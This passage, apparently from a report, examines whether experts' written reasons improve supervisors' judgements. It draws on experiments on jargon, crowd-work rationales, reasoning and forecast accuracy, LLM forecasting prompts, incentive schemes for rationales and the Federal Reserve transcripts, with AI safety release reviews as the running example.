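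Technical language could mislead a supervisor in a similar way. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo report nine experiments with 6,698 people. They found that, under some conditions, jargon made an explanation more satisfying even though it was harder to understand. Participants assumed that the jargon filled gaps in the explanation. A supervisor who doesn't know the field could easily assume the same about an expert's memo.

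### Running the trial on your own panel

An organisation can repeat this design with its own experts and supervisors. It needs past cases whose answers are now known, but which neither the experts nor the readers have seen before. For a safety team, these might be older systems whose faults came to light after release. The experts give a verdict and a written reason for each case, and the trial then has four steps:

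1. Each reader studies a case and gives a first answer.
2. A random draw, made separately for each reader and case, decides whether she sees an expert's verdict alone or the verdict with its reason.
3. She gives a second answer.
4. The organisers compare both answers with the truth, count the learning and unlearning opportunities, and apply the accounting rule.

The first answer is essential because without it nobody can tell whether the reader had something to learn or was already right. Graeber, Roth and Schesch (2025) published the full wording of their survey, which is a convenient starting point. For instance, they told listeners before the second answer that it "may or may not be different" from the first, which should reduce any pressure to switch.

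In the trial, readers who don't get reasons should still get the most informative verdict the organisation could otherwise collect, which is a probability rather than a vote if the experts can give one. The experts should write a reason for every case, even when the reader sees only the verdict. The speakers in the financial experiment did this, so any effect of explaining on their own answers was the same for both groups of listeners. The comparison therefore shows what reading a reason adds, but not whether asking for one changes the verdict.

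If the readers also give probabilities, the organisers can count an answer as right when the probability falls on the correct side of the threshold for a decision, such as cancelling a release. They should also compare Brier scores, since a reason may make a probability more accurate without moving it across the threshold.

### How many cases it takes

Suppose the organisers expect reasons to raise switching in learning opportunities from 42.8% to 55.8%, as in the financial experiment. They want an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, using a test that gives a false alarm only 5% of the time when there is no difference. The usual formula for comparing two proportions, p₁ and p₂, gives the number needed in each group:

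n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With these rates, n is 7.84 × 0.491 / 0.0169, or about 228 learning opportunities per group. If 21.2% of reader-case pairings are learning opportunities, each group needs about 1,075 pairings, making 2,150 altogether. If each reader judges 15 cases, the trial needs 144 readers. With three supervisors as the readers, each would need to judge more than 700 cases.

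The figure of 228 assumes that every learning opportunity comes from a different reader. If readers contribute several each, the trial needs more, because some people switch readily and others hardly ever do. When each reader stays in one group, the required number is 228 multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of learning opportunities per reader and r is the correlation between one reader's decisions. With 15 cases, m is about 3.2. If r is 0.1, the trial needs about 278 learning opportunities per group. Randomly assigning each reader to a group separately for each case avoids much of this increase, because stubborn and easily persuaded readers then appear in both groups.

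Results also vary from case to case, and adding readers doesn't reduce that variation. Results for the 15 financial questions varied so much that a trial with only three or four cases could give a misleading answer however many people took part. It's usually better to add cases than to have more people judge the same ones.

A trial that uses harder cases needs fewer pairings. If readers and experts are each right half of the time and their errors are independent, 25% of pairings are learning opportunities, and each group needs about 910 pairings. If they are each right 90% of the time, only 9% are learning opportunities, and each group needs more than 2,500. The organisers can measure switching on hard cases and apply the accounting rule with the shares they expect in ordinary work. This assumes that people respond to reasons the same way on easier cases, which they may not.

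Detecting harm takes a larger sample. If reasons raised switching to wrong answers from 23% to 28%, the same formula gives about 1,190 unlearning opportunities needed per group, five times the number of learning opportunities needed to detect the benefit. A trial with 228 of each could easily show that reasons help readers who start out wrong but miss the harm to those who start out right. If the experts are less accurate than the supervisor, unlearning opportunities are more common than learning opportunities, and the undetected harm could outweigh the benefit.

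### Other speakers and other questions

The financial experiment gave explanations favourable conditions, because speakers gained only if the listener got the question right. Speakers with opposed interests would have a reason to make wrong answers sound rich. Graeber and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that conspiracy theories are often very rich. AI-written explanations raise a related concern, because a language model can write fluently and at length whether or not its answer is right. Researchers use the term overreliance for accepting wrong answers from an AI adviser, which includes giving in to an unlearning opportunity.

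The speakers were also not experts. Many had little to say about questions they did not understand, and their wrong answers often came with no argument or an irrelevant one. An expert who is wrong probably still knows a lot about the subject and can write a long, well-organised memo, so right and wrong explanations may differ much less in richness on an expert panel. A supervisor may therefore gain less than the listeners did, even if her experts are far more accurate than the speakers.

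The listeners could play each recording only once and could not ask questions, whereas a supervisor can reread a memo, check its sources and ask the expert about a doubtful step. This might help her reject faulty reasoning. An organisation could test this in its own trial by letting some readers question the expert.

A false reason may keep influencing a reader who discovers it is false only after accepting it. In online experiments reported in *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026), false stories changed people's beliefs substantially, while false numbers changed them little or not at all. An expert's reason may likewise be harder to disregard than a number, although it is not quite a story.

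A reason can also change how people interpret later evidence, an effect that a trial with one case and one adviser at a time would miss. *Contagious Misinterpretations* (2026) models a population whose members share their interpretations of evidence as well as their beliefs. Some populations in the model end up unanimously believing a hypothesis they would have unanimously rejected if they had shared only their beliefs. In other cases, sharing interpretations helps them find the truth. This theoretical result doesn't show how often either happens on real panels.

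Every question in the experiment had an accepted answer, and the participants knew this. That limit is the hardest to get around. Organisations tend to consult panels about questions that nobody can settle yet. A trial on past cases can use only those that someone eventually settled, and their flaws in reasoning may be the easiest to see. A trial for a safety panel, for example, would leave out faults that nobody has found.

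## Asking for reasons without harming the judgement

Having to write a reason may change the expert's verdict, for better or worse. If the verdict gets worse, the loss could cancel what readers gain from the reason. That gain was only about three percentage points in the financial experiment, whereas in one study of basketball predictions, people who listed their reasons were five points less accurate than people who relied on intuition.

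### Copying out the passage behind a rating

The clearest evidence of a benefit comes from crowd work, in which people do short online tasks for small payments. In *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues had workers rate how relevant 700 web pages were to a search, such as one for dogs to adopt. In the standard version, workers gave only a rating on a four-point scale. In the rationale version, they also copied out two or three sentences from the page that supported the rating. Each page received five ratings in each version. The table shows how often the ratings matched an established set of relevance judgements.

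| Version | One worker | Five workers combined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating only | 65% | 86% |
| Rating and passage | 80% | 92% |
| Rating and passage, dropping ratings whose passages resembled nobody else's | – | 96% |
| Rating and passage, then review by other workers | 85% (one reviewer) | 96% (four reviewers) |

In the second row, McDonnell and colleagues ignored the passages altogether, so the improvement came from asking for them.

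However, the single-worker figures look too low. McDonnell and colleagues also measured how much the workers agreed with each other beyond chance. The rating-only version scored 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. This implies that two workers rating the same page agreed at least 80% of the time. If so, and if the majority of five was right 86% of the time, the average worker must have been right at least 73% of the time. The same calculation for the rationale version gives at least 85%. The six-point gain for five workers is therefore more reliable than the 15-point gain for one.

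McDonnell and colleagues suspect that finding a plausible passage for a random answer takes about as much work as doing the task honestly. Workers may also fear that someone will check, and the extra step may have put off people who meant to click through at random. These explanations all concern workers who might otherwise have made little effort for five cents a page, so a specialist who already reads the file carefully probably has less to gain.

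The extra time was small for practised workers. Those who completed at least 20 tasks averaged 29 seconds with the passage and 27 without. They were 8% of the workers but supplied about half of the ratings. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the same experiment, notes that rationales had doubled annotation time in Zaidan and colleagues' study. Zaidan's annotators had to highlight several phrases in each film review, whereas the crowd workers needed one passage, which they had probably already found while deciding on a rating.

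Dropping ratings where the worker had copied an unusual passage raised accuracy from 92% to 96%. The workers all had the same page in front of them, so when two copied the same sentences, both had probably found the part that settled the question. When experts on a panel give overlapping reasons, however, the supervisor risks counting the same evidence twice.

Kutlu and colleagues also argue that it's easier to check a rating against a short passage than to rate the whole page. In the two-stage version, reviewers saw the first worker's rating and passage, said whether they agreed and explained why. McDonnell and colleagues report that reviewers corrected 82% of the first worker's errors and introduced none. That would raise accuracy from 78% to 96%, which is the accuracy with four reviewers combined. With one reviewer, accuracy was 85%, so a single reviewer seems to remove only about a third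 of the errors. None of the versions showed reviewers a rating without its passage, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the passage rather than from having a second opinion.

### Tasks on which reasons do harm

Psychologists have found the opposite effect on other tasks. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 college students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analysed the reasons for their preferences agreed less with the experts than students who did not. In a second study, with 243 students, some analysed their reasons for preferring certain college courses and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than a control group's. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons can draw attention to criteria that matter little, while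 rating many attributes can make the options look more alike than they are.

Students who disagree with an expert about jam aren't necessarily wrong, so predicting events is a better test of whether giving reasons harms judgement. An article in Significance, a statistics magazine, describes an experiment by Halberstadt and Levine (1999) in which self-described basketball experts predicted the eight games of one round of the American college tournament, in 1995 and 1996. The group that listed three reasons for each prediction got 65.2% right, and the group that followed its intuition got 70.4%. Picking the betting market's favourites would have got 78.1% right.

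The difference between the groups is less than half a game per person over eight games. It is also based on only 16 games, so a few surprising results could have favoured either group. The intuition group was told to avoid analysis, so nobody was predicting in their usual way. Even if the difference is real, it could be because the instruction to use intuition helped rather than because listing reasons hurt.

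The result has not held up well. Langbehn's (2023) master's thesis, *No Evidence That Reasoned Analysis Impairs the Accuracy of (or Confidence in) Sports Forecasts*, reports five experiments that found no sign that gut feelings led to more accurate forecasts. He suggests that any advantage of gut feelings may be limited to subjective judgements and to how people feel about a decision afterwards.

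McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, found that explicit reasoning lowered the objectively measured quality of judgements on an "intuitive" task but raised quality on an "analytic" task. If this pattern is general, a safety reviewer who checks a test log against a written requirement should be able to explain her judgement without making it worse. Explaining might harm the judgement of a reviewer who decides whether a system's replies seem evasive, because she may be responding to patterns she can't describe.

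It is less clear whether expertise protects people. Mind Hacks' *when giving reasons leads to worse decisions* (2013), a blog post on this research, says that giving reasons does not distort experts' feelings in the same way. But Halberstadt and Levine's participants also described themselves as experts. One possible explanation Halberstadt and Levine offer for their result is that listing reasons may bring specific facts to mind, such as an injury or a recent upset, which draw attention away from the base rate, meaning how often teams like this one usually win. This would especially affect knowledgeable people, because they have more facts to distract them.

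### The verdict first, then the reason

In the basketball study, people thought about their reasons before predicting, and McMackin and Slovic also dealt with reasons that people consider before deciding. The results look different when the reason comes afterwards. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, had people learn to estimate the toxicity of invented bugs from features such as leg length. During training, one group had to explain its estimates in 20 of 250 rounds, immediately after giving them. These rounds were chosen at random, so people knew they might have to explain any estimate.

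The first experiment had 144 participants and a task that favours remembering similar examples. In a later test, the average error on a 50-point scale was 6.2 for people who had explained their judgements and 5.5 for people who had not. The second experiment had 110 participants and a task that favours weighing each feature, and the corresponding errors were 6.2 and 5.8. Chance could easily produce differences of this size, and Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that justification did not affect accuracy. For the first experiment, they calculate that the test results were between five and six times as likely if the instructions made no difference as if they did. But people who had explained their judgements did slightly worse in both experiments, which were too small to rule out a modest harm.

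Justifying an estimate made people less confident in it. If an expert who reports probabilities writes her reason first, this loss of confidence may move her verdict from 80% towards 50%, and the supervisor can't tell that shift from one caused by a change in the evidence.

None of these experiments compared the two orders directly. Still, the safer choice is to record the expert's verdict, ask for her reason, then let her revise the verdict, keeping both versions. Writing the reason can't affect the first verdict, although she may judge differently if she expects to explain herself. The organisers can compare the Brier scores of the first and revised verdicts on past cases with known answers, and use whichever has done better.

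To find out whether expecting to write a reason changes the first verdict, the organisers would have to choose cases at random and tell the experts beforehand that those cases won't need one. Few panels are large enough for that. A panel would need about 1,260 predictions with reasons and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss as large as the one in the basketball study, according to the usual formula for comparing two proportions. At eight predictions each, that would take more than 300 people, and more still if one person's errors tend to be correlated.

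### What the form should ask for

Organisations can ask experts for free text or give them specific fields to fill in. McDonnell and colleagues cite earlier crowd work in which compulsory open-ended comments produced a lot of unhelpful text that was hard to filter out automatically. A copied passage is easier to check, because software can confirm that it appears in the document. In pilot tests, workers given no guidance on length tended to write too little to be useful. McDonnell and colleagues also decided against single keywords, because these might encourage workers to call a page relevant just because it contained the search term.

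This format only suits questions whose answer is somewhere in the material. Even with web pages, in about 10% of cases workers found no text that supported their rating and typed a set phrase instead. A reviewer worried that nobody ran a particular test has no passage to copy, so the form also needs a free-text field.

Fields can also do harm if they call for new judgements. In *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse*, Kelly reports 19 experiments with almost 11,000 people, in which predicting the details of a sports game made some other predictions about it worse. Kelly attributes this to the details becoming easier to remember and so influencing the forecast. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Deciding How to Bet, Less Detailed Information May Be Better* describes how Suk and colleagues analysed 1.9 billion bets and found that people who bet on the exact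 score were worse at predicting whether a team would win, lose or draw than people who bet only on the result. Less skilled bettors may simply prefer to bet on exact scores, but Suk and colleagues found the same pattern in laboratory data.

For the safety review, a field that asks which test a reviewer relied on is probably harmless, since she only has to report something she has already done. Asking for the probability of each of ten possible failures requires her to make ten new predictions, so a supervisor who needs those numbers should ask for them after the reviewer has given her overall verdict.

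Organisers can ask every expert for reasons or, as in some versions of Delphi, only those whose verdicts are unusual. None of these experiments tests how the second rule affects accuracy. One risk is that an expert who doesn't want to write anything will report a number close to what she expects the others to say. The verdicts would then move closer together without any new evidence. If asking for reasons on every case is too much work, the organisers could ask every expert for reasons on a random selection of cases. That removes the incentive to conform, and the supervisor can still compare the experts' sources on the selected cases. Random selection may not reproduce the benefit found in the crowd work, where workers had to justify every rating.

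The form could also ask for the strongest reason against the expert's own verdict. This might counteract a tendency to collect only supporting facts, and the supervisor would learn what could change the expert's mind. None of the experiments on people described so far included this question, but researchers have tested similar instructions on language models.

### Asking a language model to reason first

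A supervisor can ask a language model for a forecast alone or ask it to write out its reasoning first. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, compared 38 prompts. Four models answered the same 100 yes-or-no questions about events in 2024, all settled after the models' training data ended. The control prompt asked only for a probability. Each of the others added or changed an instruction, such as telling the model to reason step by step or to begin with the base rate.

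The models' average Brier scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 50%. The next table shows how some of the prompts changed the score relative to the control. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Instruction | Change in Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| Estimate how many of 100 similar cases would happen | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 |
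| List pros and cons | −0.009 |
| Imagine that the event did and did not happen, and explain why (a "premortem") | −0.008 |
| Criticise your own answer | −0.004 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose several answers, evaluate them and select one | +0.033 |

In the main analysis, only the last two effects in the table were statistically significant after Schoenegger and colleagues corrected for the number of prompts tested, and in both cases the forecasts got worse. A simpler analysis also found small improvements from the first two instructions in the table and from one other, but not from step-by-step reasoning. The instructions to consider the other side may help slightly, but the evidence is too weak to recommend them for accuracy alone.

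Several of the reasoning prompts moved the models' forecasts further from 50%. Control forecasts were on average 13 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 17 for step-by-step reasoning and 20 for Bayesian reasoning. More extreme forecasts score worse when they are wrong, which may partly explain why Bayesian reasoning did so badly. It can't be the whole explanation, because the propose-and-select prompt produced forecasts that were about as extreme as those from step-by-step reasoning but much less accurate.

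A second study combined several instructions in one prompt and added prompts from other research and from automatic prompt generators. It also added o1 and o1-mini, two OpenAI models trained to reason before they answer. No prompt reliably beat the control. One prompt, written by experienced human forecasters, asked for odds under several conditions and made the score worse by 0.023.

o1 and o1-mini write hidden reasoning whatever the prompt, so even their control verdicts involved reasoning. All the models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently. The questions were about future events, for which the decisive evidence often didn't exist yet. A model that rates a document has the evidence in front of it, much as the crowd workers did, and might gain more from having to quote the passage it relies on, but the forecasting results can't show whether it would.

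A supervisor can test whether asking for reasons harms the judgement more easily on her own model than on people. A model can answer the same question twice in separate conversations, once with reasons and once without, so she can compare the two answers to each question. In the first study, the change in Brier score from step-by-step reasoning had a standard deviation of 0.128 across individual forecasts, so a test would need about 1,300 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.01. With only 100 questions, she could detect a change of about 0.036 with the same probability, which is slightly more than the damage from the worst prompt in the study.

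## Rewarding reasons that are true

Writing a reason takes time, even when it doesn't harm the judgement, and the usual payments for forecasts don't cover that time. Under a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, an expert earns most on average by reporting the probability she believes. A reviewer who reports 70% earns the same whether she attaches a two-page memo or nothing. If the memo takes her an hour, she is better off not writing it, even though her colleagues could have used it to tell which of their own findings were new.

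### Paying for changes in the supervisor's estimate

Srinivasan and colleagues propose a "deliberation mechanism" to make the memo worth writing. It has three steps:

1. The experts report one at a time. Each sees all the earlier reports, then states the probability she now believes, with or without a rationale.
2. After each report, the supervisor records her own probability.
3. Once the outcome is clear, the principal pays the supervisor for the accuracy of every probability she recorded. He pays each expert for how much the supervisor's accuracy improved after that expert's report.

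The payments use the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that someone gave to what happened. If a report moves the supervisor from 50% to 70%, the expert earns ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.336 if the event happens and ln(0.3/0.5) = −0.511 if it doesn't. If 70% is the right probability, she earns 0.082 on average. If she believed 70% but exaggerated and persuaded the supervisor to move to 90%, she could expect to lose 0.071.

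These payments alone don't reward an expert for writing a rationale. A supervisor who trusts the expert will adopt her 70% with or without reasons, so writing them is just extra work. But without them, later experts can't tell which evidence they share with earlier ones, and the supervisor's later estimates are less accurate. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore have the supervisor announce beforehand that she will leave her estimate unchanged after any report that comes without a rationale, so a bare verdict earns zero. They prove that, with large enough payments, it is an equilibrium for every expert to write a rationale and report her true probability, meaning that no expert could gain by being the only one to act differently.

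The principal pays the expert her score multiplied by a stake. Her average payment has to exceed her cost of writing, so the stake has to exceed that cost divided by her average score. The table lists the break-even stake for a memo that costs $50 to write, assuming the expert's probability is right.

| Supervisor moves from 50% to | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score | Break-even stake |
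| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 0.095 | −0.105 | 0.005 | about $10,000 |
| 60% | 0.182 | −0.223 | 0.020 | about $2,500 |
| 70% | 0.336 | −0.511 | 0.082 | about $610 |
| 80% | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | about $260 |
| 90% | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 | about $140 |

Rewarding small findings exposes reviewers to large losses. To make an average of $50 from moving the supervisor to 55%, a reviewer would have to risk losing about $1,050 to win about $950. Few employees would agree to that. The organisation could cover the losses with a fixed fee, which does not change the incentives as long as people receive it whether or not they write.

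Srinivasan and colleagues set the stake using the average improvement expected before the expert sees her evidence, but she presumably decides whether to write after seeing it. With a stake of $610, a reviewer who could move the supervisor to 80% would write, but one who could move the supervisor only to 60% would not. A large panel could lose many small findings this way.

The order of reports also affects how much each expert is paid. Suppose the first two of the three safety reviewers relied on the same test and the third ran her own. The first moves the supervisor from 50% to 80% and earns 0.193 on average. The second adds nothing and earns nothing, as intended. The third moves the supervisor from 80% to 94% and earns 0.081, less than half of what the first earned for evidence of the same quality. Experts would therefore want to go first, so the organisers should probably draw the order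 at random.

The scheme also gives experts less incentive to report their true reasons than their true probabilities. An expert loses money on average if she misreports her probability, but not if she invents a rationale that supports the same probability. A reviewer whose 70% rests on the March test could attribute it to a conversation with the developers and earn just as much. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest paying each expert partly for the supervisor's later scores, because a false rationale would mislead later experts about what was new. An expert who knows she is last has no successors to mislead, so this payment can't deter her from inventing a rationale.

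### Whether the supervisor would keep her promise

Once the supervisor has seen a bare 70%, she does better to use it. If she trusts the expert, moving from 50% to 70% raises her own expected score by 0.082. To ignore the report, she has to record a probability she no longer believes, and Srinivasan and colleagues prove that she always earns most by recording what she believes. They assume that she can credibly commit to ignoring a bare number, but none of the payments gives her a reason to keep that commitment. An expert who expects her to give in will send the number without the memo.

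Software could remove the supervisor's temptation to use a bare verdict by hiding each verdict until the expert has submitted a rationale. A supervisor who runs many panels also has a reputation to protect, since using one bare verdict would show every expert that rationales are optional. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest using a language model as supervisor, mainly because it can read a lot of text and needs no payment. An organisation could also program it to ignore bare verdicts.

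None of these arrangements deals with the expert who gives only "professional judgement" as a rationale, so someone has to decide what counts as one. If the standard is strict, the supervisor also loses the verdicts of experts who can recognise a fault but can't explain how they recognise it.

### When nobody will learn the answer

All these payments depend on an outcome, but many panels work on questions that events won't settle. For such cases, Srinivasan and colleagues sketch a version in which one person is both supervisor and principal. She records her probability after each report, and there is a small, constant chance that the process then ends. Her last probability stands in for the outcome, so each expert earns money for moving her probability towards its final value.

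If an expert moved her from 50% to 70% and she finished at 90%, one natural way to score the report gives 0.9 × 0.336 − 0.1 × 0.511 = 0.252. If she finished at 30%, the same report would score −0.257. An expert who wants to mislead her therefore has to hope that nobody corrects the error later. Srinivasan and colleagues argue that the error is unlikely to go uncorrected if many reports are still to come, and even less likely if the experts have to give reasons that others can criticise.

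The scheme needs a long queue of experts. With a 5% chance of ending after each report, an expert can expect 19 more reports after her own, which is more than a panel of five can supply. Raising the chance to 20% cuts the expected number to four, but then one time in five the supervisor would judge an expert's report against the belief that the report had just produced. The scheme also gives no protection against a shared mistake. If all the experts misread the same test in the same way, the supervisor's final view will contain the error. An expert who pointed out such a mistake without persuading the others would lose money.

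### Experts who want a particular decision

So far the experts have cared only about their payments. But a reviewer may also want the release to go ahead or be stopped, and then her reasons are part of an argument for that outcome. How useful her reasons are depends mostly on whether the supervisor can check them.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses cheap talk, the economists' term for claims that nobody can check and that can be made without effort or penalty. In a standard example, the right delay to a release could be anything from 0 to 10 months, all equally likely. The reviewer knows the right figure but always wants one month more, and the supervisor knows about this bias. The reviewer can't credibly name an exact figure, because the supervisor would subtract a month and the reviewer would add another to compensate.

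The reviewer can convey at most whether the right delay is below or above three months. The supervisor then chooses 1.5 months in the first case and 6.5 in the second. If the right delay is exactly three months, the reviewer wants four, which is equally far from both choices, so she has no reason to lie in either case. If her bias were 2.5 months or more, she could convey nothing.

This model predicts that a supervisor learns no more from two pages of unverifiable reasons than from a one-word verdict of "long" or "short", because a reviewer who would distort her number can distort her reasons just as easily.

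Checkable evidence changes this. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) considered a seller who can keep quiet about a product's quality but can't lie about it. Suppose a reviewer who wants the release to go ahead holds a test result of 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 100%, all equally likely. If the supervisor took silence to mean the average, 80%, reviewers with 90% or 100% would show their results. Silence would then mean an average of 70%, so a reviewer with 80% would show hers too, followed by one with 70%. In the end only a reviewer with 60% would stay silent, and the supervisor would know that silence meant 60%.

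Here a reason is worth as much as the evidence behind it, and the bias does no damage, provided the supervisor knows that the evidence exists. If there is a 50% chance that the reviewer never ran the test, silence becomes ambiguous, because reviewers with results of 60% or 70% can stay silent and be mistaken for reviewers who have no result. A sceptical supervisor will then estimate a silent reviewer's result at about 76%. An organisation can prevent this by having reviewers register their tests before running them, so that everyone knows which results should exist.

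The supervisor in Milgrom's model also has to be suspicious enough to assume the worst. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, showed that competition can make up for a lack of suspicion. For example, a product team might want an early release and a safety team a late one, with both holding the same checkable evidence. Whenever the supervisor leans towards releasing too early, the safety team gains by showing her whatever she has missed, and the product team does the same if she leans towards releasing too late, so she only has to believe what she can verify. A similar hope lies behind debate between AI systems.

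This model predicts that reasons from opposed experts are worth more than reasons from experts who all want the same thing. Three reviewers whose bonuses all depend on the release won't expose each other's omissions, however much they write. Competition also fails if only one team has access to the test logs, or if the supervisor can't tell a real log from a false one.

### Experts who want to look competent

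An expert may have no stake in the decision and still care what people think of her. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, distinguishes learning what an expert did from learning how it turned out. Observing the action can hurt the person who relies on the expert, because an expert whose actions are observed may ignore her own evidence and do what people expect of a capable expert.

Suppose people think a system is 70% likely to be safe. Half the reviewers are able and always get the right answer, the other half are weak and get it 60% of the time, and no reviewer knows which kind she is. If reviewers were honest, able ones would say "safe" 70% of the time and weak ones 54%. The supervisor never learns whether the system is safe, so she judges reviewers by their verdicts. She would put the chance that a reviewer is able at 56% after "safe" and 39% after "unsafe". A reviewer who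 cares only about her reputation will therefore say "safe" whatever she finds. Once everyone does this, the supervisor learns nothing from the verdicts about the system or about who is able.

The temptation to misreport disappears if the supervisor later learns whether the verdict was right. A reviewer whose evidence points to "unsafe" is 63% likely to be right. If she reports it honestly, the supervisor will on average think it 39% likely that she is able. If she says "safe" instead, she will probably be proved wrong, and that average falls to 23%. An earlier draft by Prat (2002) makes the general point that revealing actions and revealing consequences are complements. An organisation that publishes its experts' verdicts should, if it can, also publish whether they proved right.

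*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) reviews some other models of reputation, in which experts who know how able they are may exaggerate their differences from everyone else to look confident, instead of conforming. These models also predict a benefit called the discipline effect, in which an expert has more reason to prepare if outsiders can see her work more clearly. Theory alone doesn't settle which effect is larger.

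### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

Researchers can look for both effects in the transcripts of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. The committee had recorded its meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes, and its members believed that staff later erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that staff had kept typed transcripts all along. The committee soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later did the same for new ones. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought their words were private with what they said when they expected outsiders to read them.

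Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The formal votes already showed little disagreement. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, found disagreement with the final decision in 22% of the recommendations that members voiced between 1970 and 2008, but dissent in only 7% of formal votes. The US Supreme Court had a similar gap in the late 1800s, when dissent ran at 40% in the justices' private conferences and 9% in official decisions, according to figures cited by Meade (2005). Anyone who saw only the final verdicts of either body would have overestimated how much its members agreed.

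Meade and Stasavage (2008) found in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* that committee members became less willing to voice dissent once they knew about the transcripts. Their comparison of the years before and after 1993 fits the theory of conformity, but the economy and the committee's membership were also changing.

Hansen and colleagues studied the members' language, concentrating on the 19 people who were on the committee at the time of the change and comparing the four years before it with the four years after. In the discussion of interest-rate policy, members spoke 30% more words but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. They also used 45% more numbers. The meetings seem to have moved from conversation towards prepared speeches. Some of the drop in statements may be due to light editing of the transcripts, which staff began after 1993 and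 which could have removed short interruptions.

To get around such problems, Hansen and colleagues compared members who had little experience at the Federal Reserve with veterans in the same meetings. Newcomers have more reputation to build, so publication should affect them more. The comparison gives different results for the two main parts of a meeting:

- In the review of the economy, which members prepare for over several weeks, newcomers used more numbers and covered a wider range of topics than before, relative to veterans. For two members 20 years apart in experience, the shift in the use of numbers was 48% of the earlier average. This looks like discipline.
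- In the policy discussion, where members respond to the chairman's proposal, newcomers asked fewer questions and kept to a narrower range of topics. The shift in questions was 52% of the earlier average. Relative to veterans, they also became more likely to voice no dissent, by an estimated 3.5% of the earlier average probability of not dissenting. This looks like conformity.

The evidence on dissent is weaker than the rest. Hansen and colleagues estimated dissent from the topics that members discussed. When they used Meade and Stasavage's direct record of voiced dissent, the difference between newcomers and veterans was not statistically significant.

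To compare the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured how well each member's topics predicted what the others talked about afterwards. They found that newcomers became more influential by this measure, especially with Greenspan, and concluded that discipline mattered at least as much as conformity. That is a reasonable reading, but the measure doesn't show whether the influential members were right, since colleagues may take up a topic that misleads them.

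Iaryczower and colleagues estimate accuracy more directly, from 5,570 recommendations at 347 meetings. They also find that disagreement fell after 1993, but they estimate that members were more likely overall to recommend the right policy when they knew outsiders would read their words, though less likely during booms. They attribute the overall improvement to members hiding their personal leanings towards high or low interest rates to appear competent and unbiased. So less disagreement need not mean that the committee lost information. However, nobody observes which interest rate was right. The estimate comes from a model in which some members know the correct policy for certain and the rest care about looking like them, so its accuracy depends on how well that model describes the committee.

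Members could also have moved their real debates into private conversations, which Hansen and colleagues can't rule out. But their results were stronger among the regional bank presidents, who were based outside Washington and had fewer chances to talk to Greenspan informally.

The most useful finding for the safety reviewers is probably that publicity seems to have improved the reasons members prepared in advance but harmed open discussion once the chairman had spoken. An organisation could get some of the benefit without the harm by collecting each reviewer's written reasons before any senior person gives a view, keeping them on record under her name, and leaving the later discussion off the record.

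### Answering for the method or the result

A supervisor who has both the reasons and the outcomes must still choose whether to judge experts on how they reached their forecasts (process accountability) or only on whether those forecasts proved accurate (outcome accountability). Psychologists have tended to favour process accountability, because people who worry about results may cling to failing decisions or think less carefully.

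Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement, and that only carefully designed ones make people more self-critical. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, note that accountability has improved the calibration of probability estimates under some conditions, meaning that events people gave a 70% chance happened closer to 70% of the time.

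Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, compared process and outcome accountability in a ten-month forecasting tournament. They randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to answer for their process, their outcomes, both or neither. Contrary to the usual advice, forecasters who answered for outcomes were more accurate than those who answered for process. But those who answered for process shared more useful knowledge, which helped the people who read their explanations. Forecasters who answered for both were more accurate than the process group and gave better explanations than the outcome group.

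The combination resembles the deliberation mechanism, in which an expert must write a rationale but earns money only if the supervisor's forecast improves. The tournament didn't test that mechanism, and all its questions had answers within months. A panel that waits years for an outcome, or never gets one, would have to rely mainly on process accountability, which did less for accuracy.

The effect of accountability also depends on the kind of question. In experiments reported in *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a doctoral thesis that Tetlock supervised, accountability generally failed to improve performance on politically charged tasks and on tasks where chance played a large part, and sometimes made it worse. For questions like these, an organisation should try its accountability rules on a few panels before imposing them on all its experts.

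## Passing reasons between the experts

Experts can also read each other's reasons and revise their verdicts before the supervisor sees a final answer. This may spread evidence that only one of them had, or a mistake. Because each expert both advises the others and reads their advice, it is harder to tell whether the panel as a whole has learned anything.

### A round of Delphi

Researchers have studied this exchange mostly through Delphi. A version in which everyone gives reasons works like this:

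1. Each expert privately answers the question and writes a reason.
2. A facilitator removes the names and sends everyone a summary of the answers, such as the median, together with the reasons.
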